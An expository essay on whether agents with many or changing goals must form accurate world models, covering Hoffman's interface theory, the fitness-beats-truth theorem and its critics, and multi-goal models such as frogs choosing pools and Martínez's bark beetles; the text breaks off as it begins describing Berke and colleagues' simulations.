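# Whether agents with flexible goals must form accurate world models

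## What does it mean for an agent to have an accurate world model?

A world model is the part of an agent that represents its surroundings. It may be what an animal perceives, a pattern of activity inside a neural network, or an explicit set of predictions about which events follow which. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how accurate such a model has to be. An agent with one fixed goal can often do well with a distorted model. Some researchers, in fields from perceptual psychology to the theory of AI agents, argue that an agent with many or changing goals cannot do well with a distorted model, because each goal depends on different facts.

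Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, give the example of a frog that lays its eggs in brackish (moderately salty) pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. As far as the eggs go, a very salty pool and a fresh one are equally bad, and the frog loses nothing if the two look the same to it. But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. When it is hungry, a frog that sees fresh and very salty pools alike can only guess between them. A simplified version, with three kinds of pool and payoffs of 0 or 1, makes the clash plain:

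| Goal | Fresh | Brackish | Very salty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Feeding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A frog has to tell brackish pools from the rest to lay eggs well, and fresh pools from the rest to feed well. A frog that does both has to distinguish three groups: brackish pools, fresh pools, and all others.

### The general argument

Put generally, the argument needs six premises, and each of them has its own critics.

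1. The agent has many goals and must do well at all of them. Much of the quarrel in perceptual psychology turns on this: the fitness-beats-truth theorem, for instance, sets perception tuned to payoffs against perception tuned to reality for one payoff function at a time. Berke and colleagues grant that a dung beetle may have only a single goal for its ball of dung. With artificial agents, the worry is that they may be good at some goals and useless at others.
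2. The goals depend on different features of the world and, taken together, on every feature that matters (their "task diversity" is high). Goals that all ignore some feature give the agent no reason to register it. Disputes over which differences a shared representation must keep, and over whether many tasks can reveal the hidden variables behind the data, are disputes about this premise.
3. One internal picture serves every goal. Someone who rejects this can let the picture change with the goal, so that a hungry frog sees "fresh or not" and the same frog, ready to lay, sees "brackish or not". Berke and colleagues answer that human perception seems largely closed to such influence. They admit that this is controversial and make their argument conditional on it. For an engineer the same premise becomes the question of what to store before the goal is known.
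4. If the picture is the same in two situations, so is the agent's behaviour, and the agent falls short on any goal for which the two call for different behaviour. This is close to a logical truth. How far the agent falls short is another matter, especially if it sees little of the world or acts partly at random.
5. Evolution or training brings the agent close to the best performance open to it. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *The interface theory of perception*, stress that natural selection settles for solutions that are good enough. A similar doubt hangs over trained neural networks, which may succeed by rules of thumb.
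6. A picture that keeps apart everything the goals require amounts to an accurate model of the world. Disputes over causal knowledge, over whether different agents arrive at the same concepts, and over whether a theory's success shows it to be approximately true all turn on how much accuracy follows.

Without the last premise, the argument shows only that the agent distinguishes between any two situations whenever the difference matters to at least one of its goals. Whether that counts as having an accurate world model depends on how we define "accurate".

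### The basic terms

A *world state*, written $w$, is one complete way the relevant part of the world could be. The frog example has three. The set $W$ of all world states need not cover everything in the world. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, includes only the configurations that the agent may be asked about in its tasks. A world model is therefore accurate only relative to a choice of $W$.

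An *encoding* is a mapping $p: W \to X$ from world states to the internal states, or percepts, that represent them. Hoffman and colleagues call it a perceptual strategy. If perception is noisy, the encoding maps each world state to a probability distribution over percepts instead of a single percept.

A *payoff function* $f: W \to V$ gives the worth of each world state for one goal, where $V$ is a set of values. Each row of the frog's table is a payoff function. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* why the same part of the world can have many payoff functions. Eucalyptus leaves nourish a hungry koala, poison a hungry person, and offer nothing to a koala or person who is full and looking for a mate. The payoff depends on the organism, its condition and the kind of action as well as on the leaves, so it is a function of $w$ alone only when those other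 things are fixed. A *task* is a decision or estimation problem set by one goal, with its own payoff function.

The *posterior* is the set of probabilities an agent ought to give the world states after an observation $o$. Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$P(w \mid o) \propto P(o \mid w)\,P(w).$$

Suppose that fresh, brackish and very salty pools are equally common, and that duckweed floats on eight in ten fresh pools but only one in ten of each other kind. A frog that sees duckweed on a pool should then assign a probability of $0.8/(0.8+0.1+0.1) = 0.8$ to the pool being fresh. If the frog never tastes the water, salinity is a *latent variable*, meaning a quantity that the frog does not observe directly but that accounts for the pattern in what it does observe.

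A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action for each history of observations and, where goals vary, each goal: $a = \pi(h, g)$. Some authors let the policy give probabilities of actions instead. *Regret* is the shortfall of the agent's performance from the best possible performance on the same task:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best attainable payoff} - \text{payoff attained}.$$

If the hungry frog that can't tell fresh pools from very salty ones has to choose between one of each, it picks the right one half the time. Its expected payoff is 1/2 and the best attainable is 1, so its regret is 1/2. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a proportional version of regret, a failure rate $\delta$. An agent with $\delta = 0.25$ achieves each goal at least three quarters as often as the best possible agent would. They apply this standard to goals up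 to some *goal depth*, the number of subgoals that the agent must reach in sequence. Feeding and then laying eggs is a goal of depth two.

Finally, a *transition model* gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Here $s$ replaces $w$ because the state now changes over time. If hopping upstream from a brackish pool takes the frog to a fresh one nine times in ten, the model's probability for that transition is 0.9.

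*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the standard two-step procedure for updating the posterior. The agent first uses the transition model to adjust its old probabilities to account for its latest action, then reweights them by how likely the new observation is in each state.

### Five kinds of accuracy

Zhu finds the meaning of "world model" still "surprisingly ambiguous", and "accurate" is ambiguous too. Researchers judge the accuracy of models by at least five standards, and a model can meet one and fail another.

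The least demanding requirement is that the model *keeps distinctions*, so that different world states produce different percepts. In its strict form, no two states may share a percept, so $p(w_1) = p(w_2)$ only if $w_1 = w_2$. Few agents need that much. Dalla Riva works with a relative form, ecological veridicality, which lets an encoding give two states the same percept as long as none of the agent's tasks distinguishes them. The frog that only lays eggs meets this standard with two percepts, but the same encoding fails if the frog also has to eat. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) states the underlying step formally: if a representation takes the same value on two inputs, every rule that depends only on the representation returns the same answer for both, so at least one answer is wrong when the task requires different ones.

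The amount of information in an encoding is a poor guide to whether it keeps the distinctions a task needs. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must name the left-hand digit of one of four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. One encoding sorts the states into {00, 01} and {10, 11}. It holds one bit of information and always permits the right answer. Another merges 00 with 10 and keeps 01 and 11 separate. Half the time it identifies the state exactly, which gives two bits, and half the time it leaves two candidates, which gives one, so it holds 1.5 bits on average. But when two candidates remain, the agent has to guess the digit, so its accuracy is only $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 75\%$.

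A model may also preserve *relations* between states, such as which of two pools is saltier. Mathematicians call a mapping that carries structure from one set to another a *homomorphism*. To preserve order, the mapping must satisfy $p(w_1) \le p(w_2)$ whenever $w_1 < w_2$. Prakash and colleagues use the everyday example of loudness. Within the range of human hearing, a sound wave of greater amplitude sounds louder, so loudness preserves the order of amplitudes. But for a 3000-hertz tone, loudness grows only as about the 0.67th power of amplitude, so equal steps in amplitude do not sound like equal steps in loudness, and one therefore has to specify which structure an encoding preserves.

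Hoffman and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a resource whose quantity ranges from 0 to 100 and whose payoff peaks at about 50. Two creatures each see the quantity as one of four colours. The first sees red for 0 to 25, yellow for 25 to 50, green for 50 to 75 and blue above that, so its encoding preserves order. When it sees green, it knows the quantity fairly well, but the payoff could be anything from nearly the maximum to less than a quarter of it. The second sees blue for quantities near 50, green for those a little further away on either side, then yellow, then red at both ends. When it sees green, it knows a good deal about the payoff but not whether there is too much or too little of the resource.

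In this debate, *veridical* means preserving the world's structure, which for Berke and colleagues' simulated creatures is the order of its states. An *interface strategy* groups states by payoff, as the second creature does. Veridical and interface strategies coincide when more of a resource is always better.

An agent can distinguish states of the world without preserving the relations between them, or preserve those relations while missing some distinctions. A frog that sees fresh water as light grey, brackish water as black and very salty water as mid-grey can tell all three apart, but it has scrambled their order. A frog that sees only "very salty" and "less than very salty" has kept the order but can't tell fresh water from brackish, a distinction it needs. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, bases a defence of truthful perception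 on such relations, arguing that percepts need not resemble their objects to be truthful about how things in the world relate to one another.

A third kind of accuracy concerns uncertainty, which neither standard covers. An agent *holds the right probabilities* when its degrees of confidence match the posterior. A frog could have separate percepts for all three kinds of pool and still treat duckweed as proof of fresh water. For many purposes the mistake would do no harm, since "fresh" is the best guess anyway. But if a plunge into very salty water were fatal, the remaining one-in-ten chance would matter a lot. How much of the posterior an agent needs therefore depends on its payoffs, and an agent whose goals have very unequal stakes needs more of it than a best guess.

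All three standards concern the current state of the world. AI researchers more often use a fourth, *predicting what actions do*. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on the agent's actions. The model need not reproduce the world in full detail. Richens and colleagues define a world model precisely, as any approximation $\hat P$ to the transition model $P$ whose error has a known limit, $|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le \epsilon$. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that a network represent the present state, and deliberately leave actions out. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network tracks the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. Because these definitions differ,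 two researchers can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

*Knowing causes* requires even more. Suppose the state records both salinity and duckweed. A transition model gives the probability that the next pool upstream is fresh and covered in duckweed. That probability could be the same whether fresh water lets duckweed grow or duckweed somehow freshens the water. The two hypotheses make different predictions only if something intervenes to change one of the variables. For example, removing the duckweed would turn the water salty only under the second hypothesis. Richens and colleagues show more generally that, for two variables at the same moment, almost any set of transition probabilities fits either causal direction. They add that a transition model does contain some causal information, since it records the effects of the agent's own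 actions.

### Information present and information used

Finding accurate information inside an agent does not show that the agent uses it. Li and colleagues say that a network *contains* a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps the network's internal state to a simplified image of the world. The function has to be simple because a complicated one might do all the modelling itself. They also check that no equally simple function can compute the same image directly from the input data, because that would mean the network's processing wasn't needed to produce it.

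A network might encode a world model in one group of internal variables but compute its output entirely from another, so that the model plays no part in its behaviour. To show that the network uses the model, an experimenter has to change the variables that encode it and see whether the output changes as it would if the world had changed in the corresponding way.

Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues measure separately how much information about the right answer is in an agent's representation and how much is in its action. An agent that sorts the four states perfectly by their left-hand digit but always answers "0" scores one bit on the first measurement and zero on the second.

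In theorems on goal-directed agents, "contains" has yet another meaning. Richens and colleagues ask whether an outsider could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone (its choices for each history and goal), without examining the agent's internals. They state explicitly that even if the outsider could, this would not show that the agent plans with those probabilities or, in any deeper sense, knows them.

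### Useful and necessary

An agent with a good transition model can try out plans before it acts and can reuse what it has learned when its goal changes. This makes the model useful, but showing that it is necessary requires a proof that no agent could reach a given level of performance on a given set of tasks without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied that such models are necessary in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). He argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from direct interaction with it. Part of AI has followed that line with "model-free" learning, which trains a policy directly from experience without building an explicit model of how the world changes.

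Whether such agents refute the necessity claim depends on what "contains" means. Li and colleagues note that a lookup table could predict every next board in noughts and crosses from the list of moves so far, but they decline to call that a model of the game. On the policy-based definition, inner workings don't matter, so even a table contains a world model if someone could recover the transition probabilities from the choices it lists. Brooks could therefore accept a proof that flexible agents must have world models in the policy-based sense and still say that nothing inside them looks like one.

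A claim that agents need an accurate world model also has to specify the tasks and how much regret is allowed, because with few enough tasks, a single counterexample can refute it. The frog that only lays eggs is a counterexample because it can do as well as any frog could without ever registering whether a bad pool is too salty or too fresh.

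## Why might natural selection favour useful perceptions over true ones?

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that every animal, humans included, is in much the same position as the frog that only lays eggs. Perception researchers usually think that evolution has made perception broadly accurate, because animals that saw the world more truly outcompeted those that saw it less truly. Hoffman replies that selection rewards only reproductive success, so accurate perception spreads only where it brings more offspring.

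Hoffman's *interface theory* compares perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a text file may be blue, rectangular and in the top corner of the screen, but the file itself has none of these properties. A user who drags the icon to the bin still loses the file, and would get less done if the screen showed the voltages in the circuits instead. On Hoffman's view, physical objects are our icons, and space and time are the desktop. We have good reason to avoid a snake, just as a user has good reason to keep a half-written essay out of the bin, without having to believe that the icon resembles what lies behind it.

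Some animals rely on crude cues. In *There will never be a theory of everything*, Hoffman describes the jewel beetles of Western Australia, whose females are dimpled, glossy and brown. Males try to mate with beer bottles that have the same features. Certain dragonflies and mayflies find water by its polarised reflections, so they also lay eggs on oil slicks and asphalt, where the eggs die. These cases show that a rule of thumb can serve a species for a very long time, but not how common such rules are. A defender of accurate perception can also attribute the failures to litter and tarmac that the insects never evolved to deal with. Hoffman and his collaborators have therefore looked for a more general argument in evolutionary game theory.

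### Games in which looking costs something

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) divides perceptual strategies into nested classes. A naive realist's percepts copy the world exactly. A critical realist's percepts preserve relations in the world, such as order. An interface strategy may be any mapping from the world to percepts, so the interface class contains the other two. The best interface strategy therefore always does at least as well as the best realist one, and the interesting question is when it does better.

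In the simplest game, two agents choose among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. A "truth" agent sees the exact quantities. A "simple" agent sees green if the food exceeds some threshold and red otherwise, and picks a green territory at random if there is one. Seeing more takes longer, so the simple agent chooses first when the two kinds meet. Truth agents also use more energy, which is subtracted from what they gain.

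The best threshold for the simple agent is the maximum divided by $\sqrt{3}$, here about 58. Choosing first, it then collects 69.7 units on average, against 75.5 for an agent that chooses first with perfect knowledge. One crude distinction is enough to secure 92% of the attainable payoff. The formulas give these average payoffs before any charge for energy:

| | Against simple | Against truth |
|---|---|---|
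| Simple | 59.1 | 69.7 |
| Truth | 55.1 | 63.0 |

The simple strategy scores higher than the truth strategy in both columns, so in a large population it drives truth to extinction. But this advantage comes entirely from its head start. If a coin toss always decided which strategy chose first, and energy use didn't count against either, truth would win 65.3 to 59.1 in the first column and 63.0 to about 57 in the second.

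The simple agent's percepts are true but incomplete, since green always means more food than red. They win in this game because they convey enough of the truth while using few resources. Whether gathering more information is worth the resources also depends on the period over which one adds up its effects on fitness. *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?* (Angelucci et al.) considers information that lowers an organism's fitness when it gathers it but raises it in the long run.

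The stronger result concerns payoffs that peak at an intermediate quantity. When Mark and colleagues added interface strategies to the competition, these could drive both kinds of realist to extinction. Hoffman and colleagues' 2015 statement of the theory describes a later simulation by Mark in which the perceptual strategies evolve. Robots gather cans from squares that hold 0 to 10 cans each, with respective payoffs of 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. A robot sees each square as either red or green, so there are $2^{11} = 2048$ ways to assign colours to the eleven quantities. After 500 generations, the successful robots all saw one colour for 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and the other colour for 2 to 8.

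If all numbers of cans are equally common, a square of the first colour yields 0.5 on average and a square of the second yields 6.6. If the robot instead preserved order by splitting the range into 0–5 and 6–10, the averages would be 4.8 and 3.8, and the colours would be little help in deciding where to forage.

But a third colour would remove the conflict. A robot that saw red for 0–1 cans, green for 2–8 and blue for 9–10 would preserve order, and it could forage exactly as well as the evolved robots by treating red and blue alike. The evolved robots fail to preserve order because they have only two colours. Hoffman and colleagues answer that complexity puts realists at a greater disadvantage, because they then have to carry more irrelevant detail. This is again an argument about the resources perception requires, and its strength depends on how much an extra percept would add to what a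 real nervous system needs.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Results from games depend on the numbers the modellers choose. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, wanted a result for payoff functions in general. In their model, an agent faces several territories and has one percept $x$ of each. It knows how percepts arise from world states and how common each state is, so it can calculate the posterior $P(w \mid x)$. It also knows each state's payoff. The two strategies differ in how they use the posterior.

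The *truth* strategy finds the likeliest state for each percept, looks up what that state pays, and picks the percept with the highest result:

$$w_x = \arg\max_w P(w \mid x), \qquad \text{choose } x \text{ to maximise } f(w_x).$$

The *fitness-only* strategy averages the payoffs of all the states, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the percept with the highest average:

$$F(x) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\, f(w), \qquad \text{choose } x \text{ to maximise } F(x).$$

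Suppose that there are three states, A, B and C, which pay 5, 0 and 6, and that an agent has to choose between two signals:

| | A (pays 5) | B (pays 0) | C (pays 6) | Payoff of likeliest state | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 5 | 4.90 |
| Signal 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 6 | 3.65 |

The truth agent takes signal 1 to mean A and signal 2 to mean C. It picks signal 2 because C is worth 6 and A is worth 5, and it earns 3.65 on average. The fitness-only agent picks signal 1 and earns 4.9. Prakash and colleagues give a similar case with three foods, in which the truth agent earns 5 and the fitness-only agent earns 6.6.

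How often does this happen? According to the theorem, if one considers all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, fitness-only strictly dominates truth with a probability of at least

$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of percepts. To dominate strictly is to earn at least as much as the rival strategy against either kind of opponent, and more against at least one. With three percepts the bound is 0, so it guarantees nothing. With five it is one half, and with 101 it is 98%.

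The proof has two steps, and the first is sound. Fitness-only picks the percept with the highest expected payoff, so by definition no other choice has a higher average payoff. Whenever the two strategies rank different percepts highest, fitness-only earns more against both kinds of opponent.

The second step, which is much weaker, estimates how often the two strategies favour different percepts. Prakash and colleagues count $n$ ways for both strategies to favour the same percept out of $n$, divide by the $n(n-1)/2$ ways of pairing percepts, and get $2/(n-1)$ as the probability that they favour the same one. But $n(n-1)/2$ counts only pairs of different percepts, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 2 when $n = 2$. The calculation also treats every pairing as equally likely, although both strategies use the same payoffs and the same posterior and so tend to agree.

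Suppose each percept leaves two candidate states, one somewhat likelier than the other, and one state in the whole world, drawn at random, has a vastly higher payoff than all the rest. Half the time, that state is the likelier of its pair, and both strategies then favour the same percept, however many percepts there are. The bound therefore fails for some ways of drawing payoff functions at random, and the proof doesn't specify a way for which it holds.

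### What the losing strategy throws away

The worked example shows a more basic problem. A third agent that cares a great deal about truth would record how probable A, B and C are after each signal, and consult the payoffs only when it has to choose. It would then weight the payoffs by the probabilities, get 4.9 and 3.65, and pick signal 1, just as the fitness-only agent does.

The fitness-only agent uses the whole posterior over true states, while the truth agent discards most of it. After signal 2, the truth agent acts as if C were certain, even though there is a 60% chance that the state is something else, including a 35% chance that it is B, which yields no fitness. The model gives both agents the same mapping from states to percepts, so the theorem compares two ways of using the same percepts to make decisions. On its own, it implies nothing about which percepts evolution would produce.

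The comparison can still be defended. Many models of vision treat perception as a search for the likeliest scene, and when we look at a table we see just one table. The published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), also states the result conditionally: *if* perception is inference to states of the objective world, then a strategy that maximises expected payoff does better. On that reading, the theorem is meant to undermine its opponents' own assumption, but it succeeds only against those who think a creature chooses by its single best guess. Prakash and colleagues note that picking the likeliest state makes sense when all errors are equally bad, and that other ways of weighing errors call for other estimates. Standard decision theory already recommends weighting payoffs by the full posterior when the stakes are unequal, so someone who believes perception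 is accurate can accept the theorem and still hold that view.

### How often do payoffs and structure come apart?

The psychologist Jacob Feldman made a related complaint about the games. Evolution favours fitness by definition, he argued, so fitness is bound to win if modellers set up a game in which it is uncorrelated with truth. The harder question is whether true beliefs tend to increase fitness. Feldman is not defending accurate perception, since he doubts that calling a percept "veridical" means anything. But his complaint is fair, and answering it requires some idea of how often payoffs diverge from the world's structure.

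In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash and colleagues try to find out by counting. Take $n$ world states in order of quantity and $m$ possible payoffs, and consider every payoff function that reaches the maximum payoff at least once. The fraction of them that preserve order (or exactly reverse it) is

$$\frac{2\binom{n+m-2}{m-1}}{m^n-(m-1)^n}.$$

With five states and five payoffs, this share is about 7%. With ten of each it is about one in 67,000, and it tends to zero as the numbers grow. The paper has similar results for three other structures: rearrangements of objects, cycles such as the directions round a compass, and the sets of events to which one can assign probabilities. For twelve directions and twelve payoffs, only 12 of about 5.8 trillion payoff functions preserve the cycle. That test is strange, however, because it also arranges the payoffs in a circle, with the largest next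 to the smallest. People who think that we see directions correctly have no reason to expect payoffs to be arranged that way.

All these fractions depend on treating every payoff function as equally likely. The great majority of these functions jump up and down between neighbouring quantities, as if a pinch more salt could make a good meal deadly and another pinch could make it good again. Prakash and colleagues reply that equal weighting is the standard unbiased choice, and that anyone who prefers another must derive it from the logic of natural selection. This misplaces the burden of proof. Similar amounts of salt have similar effects on a body because of chemistry, and natural selection operates on the payoffs that result.

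Their better argument is based on homeostasis, the need of living things to keep their internal conditions within narrow limits. They point out that humans need air with between 19.5% and 23.5% oxygen. The payoff is equally bad below and above that range, so the payoff function doesn't preserve the order of oxygen levels, even though it is smooth. Peaked payoffs like this one are surely common. But they don't distinguish too little of something from too much, and the psychologist Barton Anderson objects that an animal needs exactly that information to know what to do about it.

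Prakash and colleagues argue that even if payoff functions come close to preserving the world's structure, selection doesn't particularly favour perceptions that do the same. Such functions will be equally close to preserving countless structures that the world doesn't have.

Even if one accepts the counting, the theorems are about payoff functions, so they support a conclusion about percepts only if percepts contain no more structure than the payoffs that shaped them. The robot with three colours is a counterexample. Its colours preserve order even though the payoffs for cans don't, and it loses nothing by having that extra structure.

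### What do percepts represent?

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects that nobody can say whether a percept is true before saying what it represents. The beetle on the bottle is wrong if its percept represents "here is a mate", but if it represents "here is something dimpled, glossy and brown", the beetle is right about the bottle and acts unwisely. Cohen likewise argues that the winning agents in the evolutionary games have percepts that accurately represent high and low payoffs. On this account, every game is a contest between two accurate strategies that represent different things. Cohen adds that real animals generally detect payoffs by detecting properties such as colour and shape, so selection for detecting payoffs also favours detecting those properties.

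Prakash and colleagues respond that an error-correcting code can reveal that a message is corrupted even to someone who does not know what it means. This works only because sender and receiver have agreed beforehand which strings are valid. The interface models need a similar agreement. We can say that one creature's colours preserve the order of quantities and another's do not only if someone has stipulated an order for the colours, such as red, yellow, green, blue. Changing that order changes which creatures' colours count as preserving the order of quantities. The models therefore already contain some of what Cohen asks for.

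Hoffman and colleagues also reply that payoffs aren't features of the objective world, since they would vanish if the organism did. But once the organism, its condition and its action are fixed, the payoff depends only on the state of the world. A robot that sees the high-payoff colour has learned something true about the square, that it holds between 2 and 8 cans. But its colours don't preserve the order of the quantities. The two sides mostly agree about what the robot knows, and disagree about whether to call that veridical. If veridical percepts have to preserve order, Hoffman is right about the two-colour robot.

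### Does the argument refute itself?

Hoffman uses the theory of evolution to argue that perception hides reality, but biologists worked out that theory by looking at fossils, animals and the results of breeding. If perception hides reality, it is hard to see what supports the theory. In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, a critic calls Hoffman's thesis self-contradictory and says it ends in solipsism, the position that one can know only that one's own mind exists. Singh and Prakash, in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, respond to the psychologist John Hummel, who also thinks the argument degenerates into solipsism. Hoffman and colleagues reject the label because they hold that there is a reality beyond any one observer's experience, though their theory does not specify what it is like.

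Hoffman responds to the charge of self-defeat by saying that critics misunderstand scientific theories, which are provisional models. A good theory, he says, may lead to its own replacement. Prakash and colleagues answer more specifically that the core of evolutionary theory is an abstract procedure (variation, selection and retention) that assumes nothing about DNA, organisms or physical resources. The procedure can therefore be applied to any world, including one that is nothing like the world we see.

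Together these replies deal with the charge of outright contradiction, since one may start from a set of assumptions and show that they undermine one another. But such an argument doesn't settle which assumption to drop, and the equal weighting of payoff functions looks like a better candidate than the accuracy of perception. Retreating to the abstract core of variation, selection and retention also weakens Hoffman's case, because that core doesn't determine how payoffs relate to the world. The evidence that peaked payoffs are common comes from facts about oxygen, salt and blood sugar, which people discovered with their senses and with instruments they read by eye. Without those facts, Hoffman has only the counting argument.

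### One payoff function at a time

None of these models covers the case where a single way of perceiving has to serve several payoff functions, and this matters more here than any of the objections. The food game has one rule that turns quantities into payoffs. The robots live for 500 generations under the same eleven payoffs. The fitness-beats-truth theorem assumes a specific payoff function that is fixed and known to the organism, and the counting theorems fix the organism, its condition and the type of action before they consider any payoff function. Simulations with many payoff functions do cover this case, and so does Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth*.

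Prakash and colleagues consider the objection that payoffs change over time. They answer that both strategies face the same payoff function at any given moment, so the theorem applies at every moment. This is correct for the fitness-only strategy as they define it, which recalculates its average payoffs from the posterior each time. It is not correct for a creature that has kept only the information needed for one payoff function. Suppose the payoffs in the worked example change so that B pays 6 and A and C pay nothing. An agent that still has the probabilities calculates new averages of 0.6 for signal 1 and 2.1 for signal 2, and switches to signal 2. An agent that remembers only the old averages, 4.9 and 3.65, keeps choosing signal 1.

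## Do many goals make accurate perception the fittest kind?

Hoffman and Singh (2012) raised this question in *Computational Evolutionary Perception*. As organisms become more complex, they acquire more kinds of action, and with them more payoff functions. A representation that serves many payoff functions can't fit any one of them closely, but it might fit the structure of the world more closely instead. Hoffman and Singh suspected that it usually doesn't. They compared such a representation to a regression line, which passes as near as possible to a set of data points, and saw no reason why the best fit to many payoff functions should also fit the world. But they thought only detailed mathematical models could settle the question.

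A creature that tuned its percepts to the average of its payoff functions, as the regression line suggests it would, could miss differences that matter to it. If the frog lays eggs and feeds equally often, fresh and brackish pools are each worth 1/2 on average, and very salty pools are worth 0. A frog tuned to the average would see fresh and brackish pools as alike, though they are the two it most needs to tell apart. Berke and colleagues point out that fitness depends on how useful a thing is at the moment of action. The average of an apple's worth as food and its worth as a missile doesn't help someone who is hungry or someone facing a predator.

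### Single needs with several payoff functions

Even one bodily need can involve more than one payoff function. Barton Anderson objected in 2015 that an animal must be able to tell too little salt from too much. He reasoned that only payoffs matter for how a species adapts over many generations, but an individual animal can also correct an imbalance within its own lifetime if it knows the direction of the error. Anderson concluded that perceived saltiness should rise steadily with the amount of salt, and that only the animal's preference should peak in the middle.

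Written out by action, the example has the same form as the frog's two goals:

| Action | Too little salt | About right | Too much salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat salt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drink water | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An animal that has to choose among these actions needs a different percept for each state. This supports Anderson's objection but doesn't fully support the conclusion, because three percepts in a scrambled order would work equally well.

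Angelucci et al. think Anderson's objection points in the right direction, but that changing payoffs are a more basic problem. They imagine sparrows that prefer large worms. Because the sparrows leave small worms alone, a mutation that makes worms smaller spreads, and each sparrow then needs more worms. Sparrows with percepts tuned to the old payoffs still see the old number as ideal, and natural selection may take generations to retune their visual systems. Sparrows that see the number and size of the worms can move to a better patch. In the paper's model, the interface strategy does better while the environment stays the same but loses once it changes.

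John Hummel made a similar objection, that the best quantity of a resource might be 50 today and 75 tomorrow. Singh and Prakash reply that there is no reason in principle why interface strategies can't adapt as quickly as veridical ones. But if a creature's colours show only how far a quantity is from 50, it can't tell 25 from 75 however it uses them, so the colours themselves would have to change when the best quantity changes. If its colours preserve the order of the quantities, it only has to change which colour it prefers.

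### One representation or several?

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the argument from many tasks in the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* discussion. He describes a world of block towers in which all that matters is whether a tower will fall. On Hoffman's logic, two stable towers of quite different shapes should look identical, but people can also count the blocks and tell which way an unstable tower will topple. Lupyan adds that five-foot and ten-foot plastic hamburgers are equally useless as food, but that this is no reason for them to look the same, because they differ in size, weight and much else.

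Singh and Prakash agree that perception has to deal with many tasks and that this makes it sensitive to many features, but they deny that this makes it true. Evolution could build a separate representation for each payoff function, which would fit well but require enormous resources, or a single representation for all of them, which would need few resources but fit badly. They expect a compromise in which each representation handles a group of similar payoff functions, and suggest that separate senses such as vision and smell may have arisen this way. Hoffman and Singh had already called a single representation for every kind of action "extremely unlikely".

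If the specialised representations all operate at once, however, they keep the same distinctions as a shared representation would. A frog with one percept for "fresh or not" and another for "brackish or not" has a different pair of percepts for each of the three kinds of pool. But it has no sign that brackish water lies between the other two in saltiness. Specialised representations therefore answer well the claim that many goals make perception preserve relations, but pointing to them does little to answer the claim that many goals make it keep distinctions.

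### Martínez's beetles

The philosopher Manolo Martínez presented an early model with more than one payoff function in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019). Some bark beetles use both smell and bark colour to decide which trees to breed and feed on. In the model, a beetle chooses among three trees, each with an odour whose strength lies between 0 and 1. The beetle perceives the strength as one of four percepts, ranked from lowest to highest. The ideal strength is 0.2 if the trees have dark bark and 0.8 if they have light bark. The payoff follows a bell curve centred on the ideal, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The beetle can see the bark colour, and it picks the tree with the lowest-ranked percept when the bark is dark and the highest-ranked when it is light.

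| Encoding of odour | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Tuned to one kind of bark | 0.40 |
| Tuned to both kinds at once | 0.44 |
| Order-preserving | 0.66 |

The encoding tuned to both kinds of bark does badly because it gives the same top percept to odours near 0.2 and odours near 0.8. A beetle that uses it often picks a tree whose odour would be ideal if the bark were different. With only one bell curve, centred on 0.5, Martínez found the opposite result, with 0.67 for the best interface encoding and 0.48 for the best order-preserving one. The order-preserving encoding does better once the peaks of the two curves are roughly one standard deviation apart.

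Martínez describes the beetle as combining two sources of information, but the colour of the bark acts as a goal because it determines which payoff function applies. The model's main weakness is that the beetle always chooses the lowest or the highest percept in a fixed ranking, so it can only exploit percepts that come in a useful order. If a third kind of tree were best at an odour of 0.5, the beetle would have no good way to choose under this rule. Martínez's result does not show whether perception that preserves order would still be fittest if the beetle could rank the percepts differently for each kind of bark.

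### The simulations of Berke and colleagues

Berke and colleagues removed this restriction, which let them study far more than two goals. They reused the set-up of the can-gathering robots, with eleven ordered resources, here numbered 1 to 11, and two colours, red and green. Each run of the simulation started with 1,000 agents whose encodings were random.

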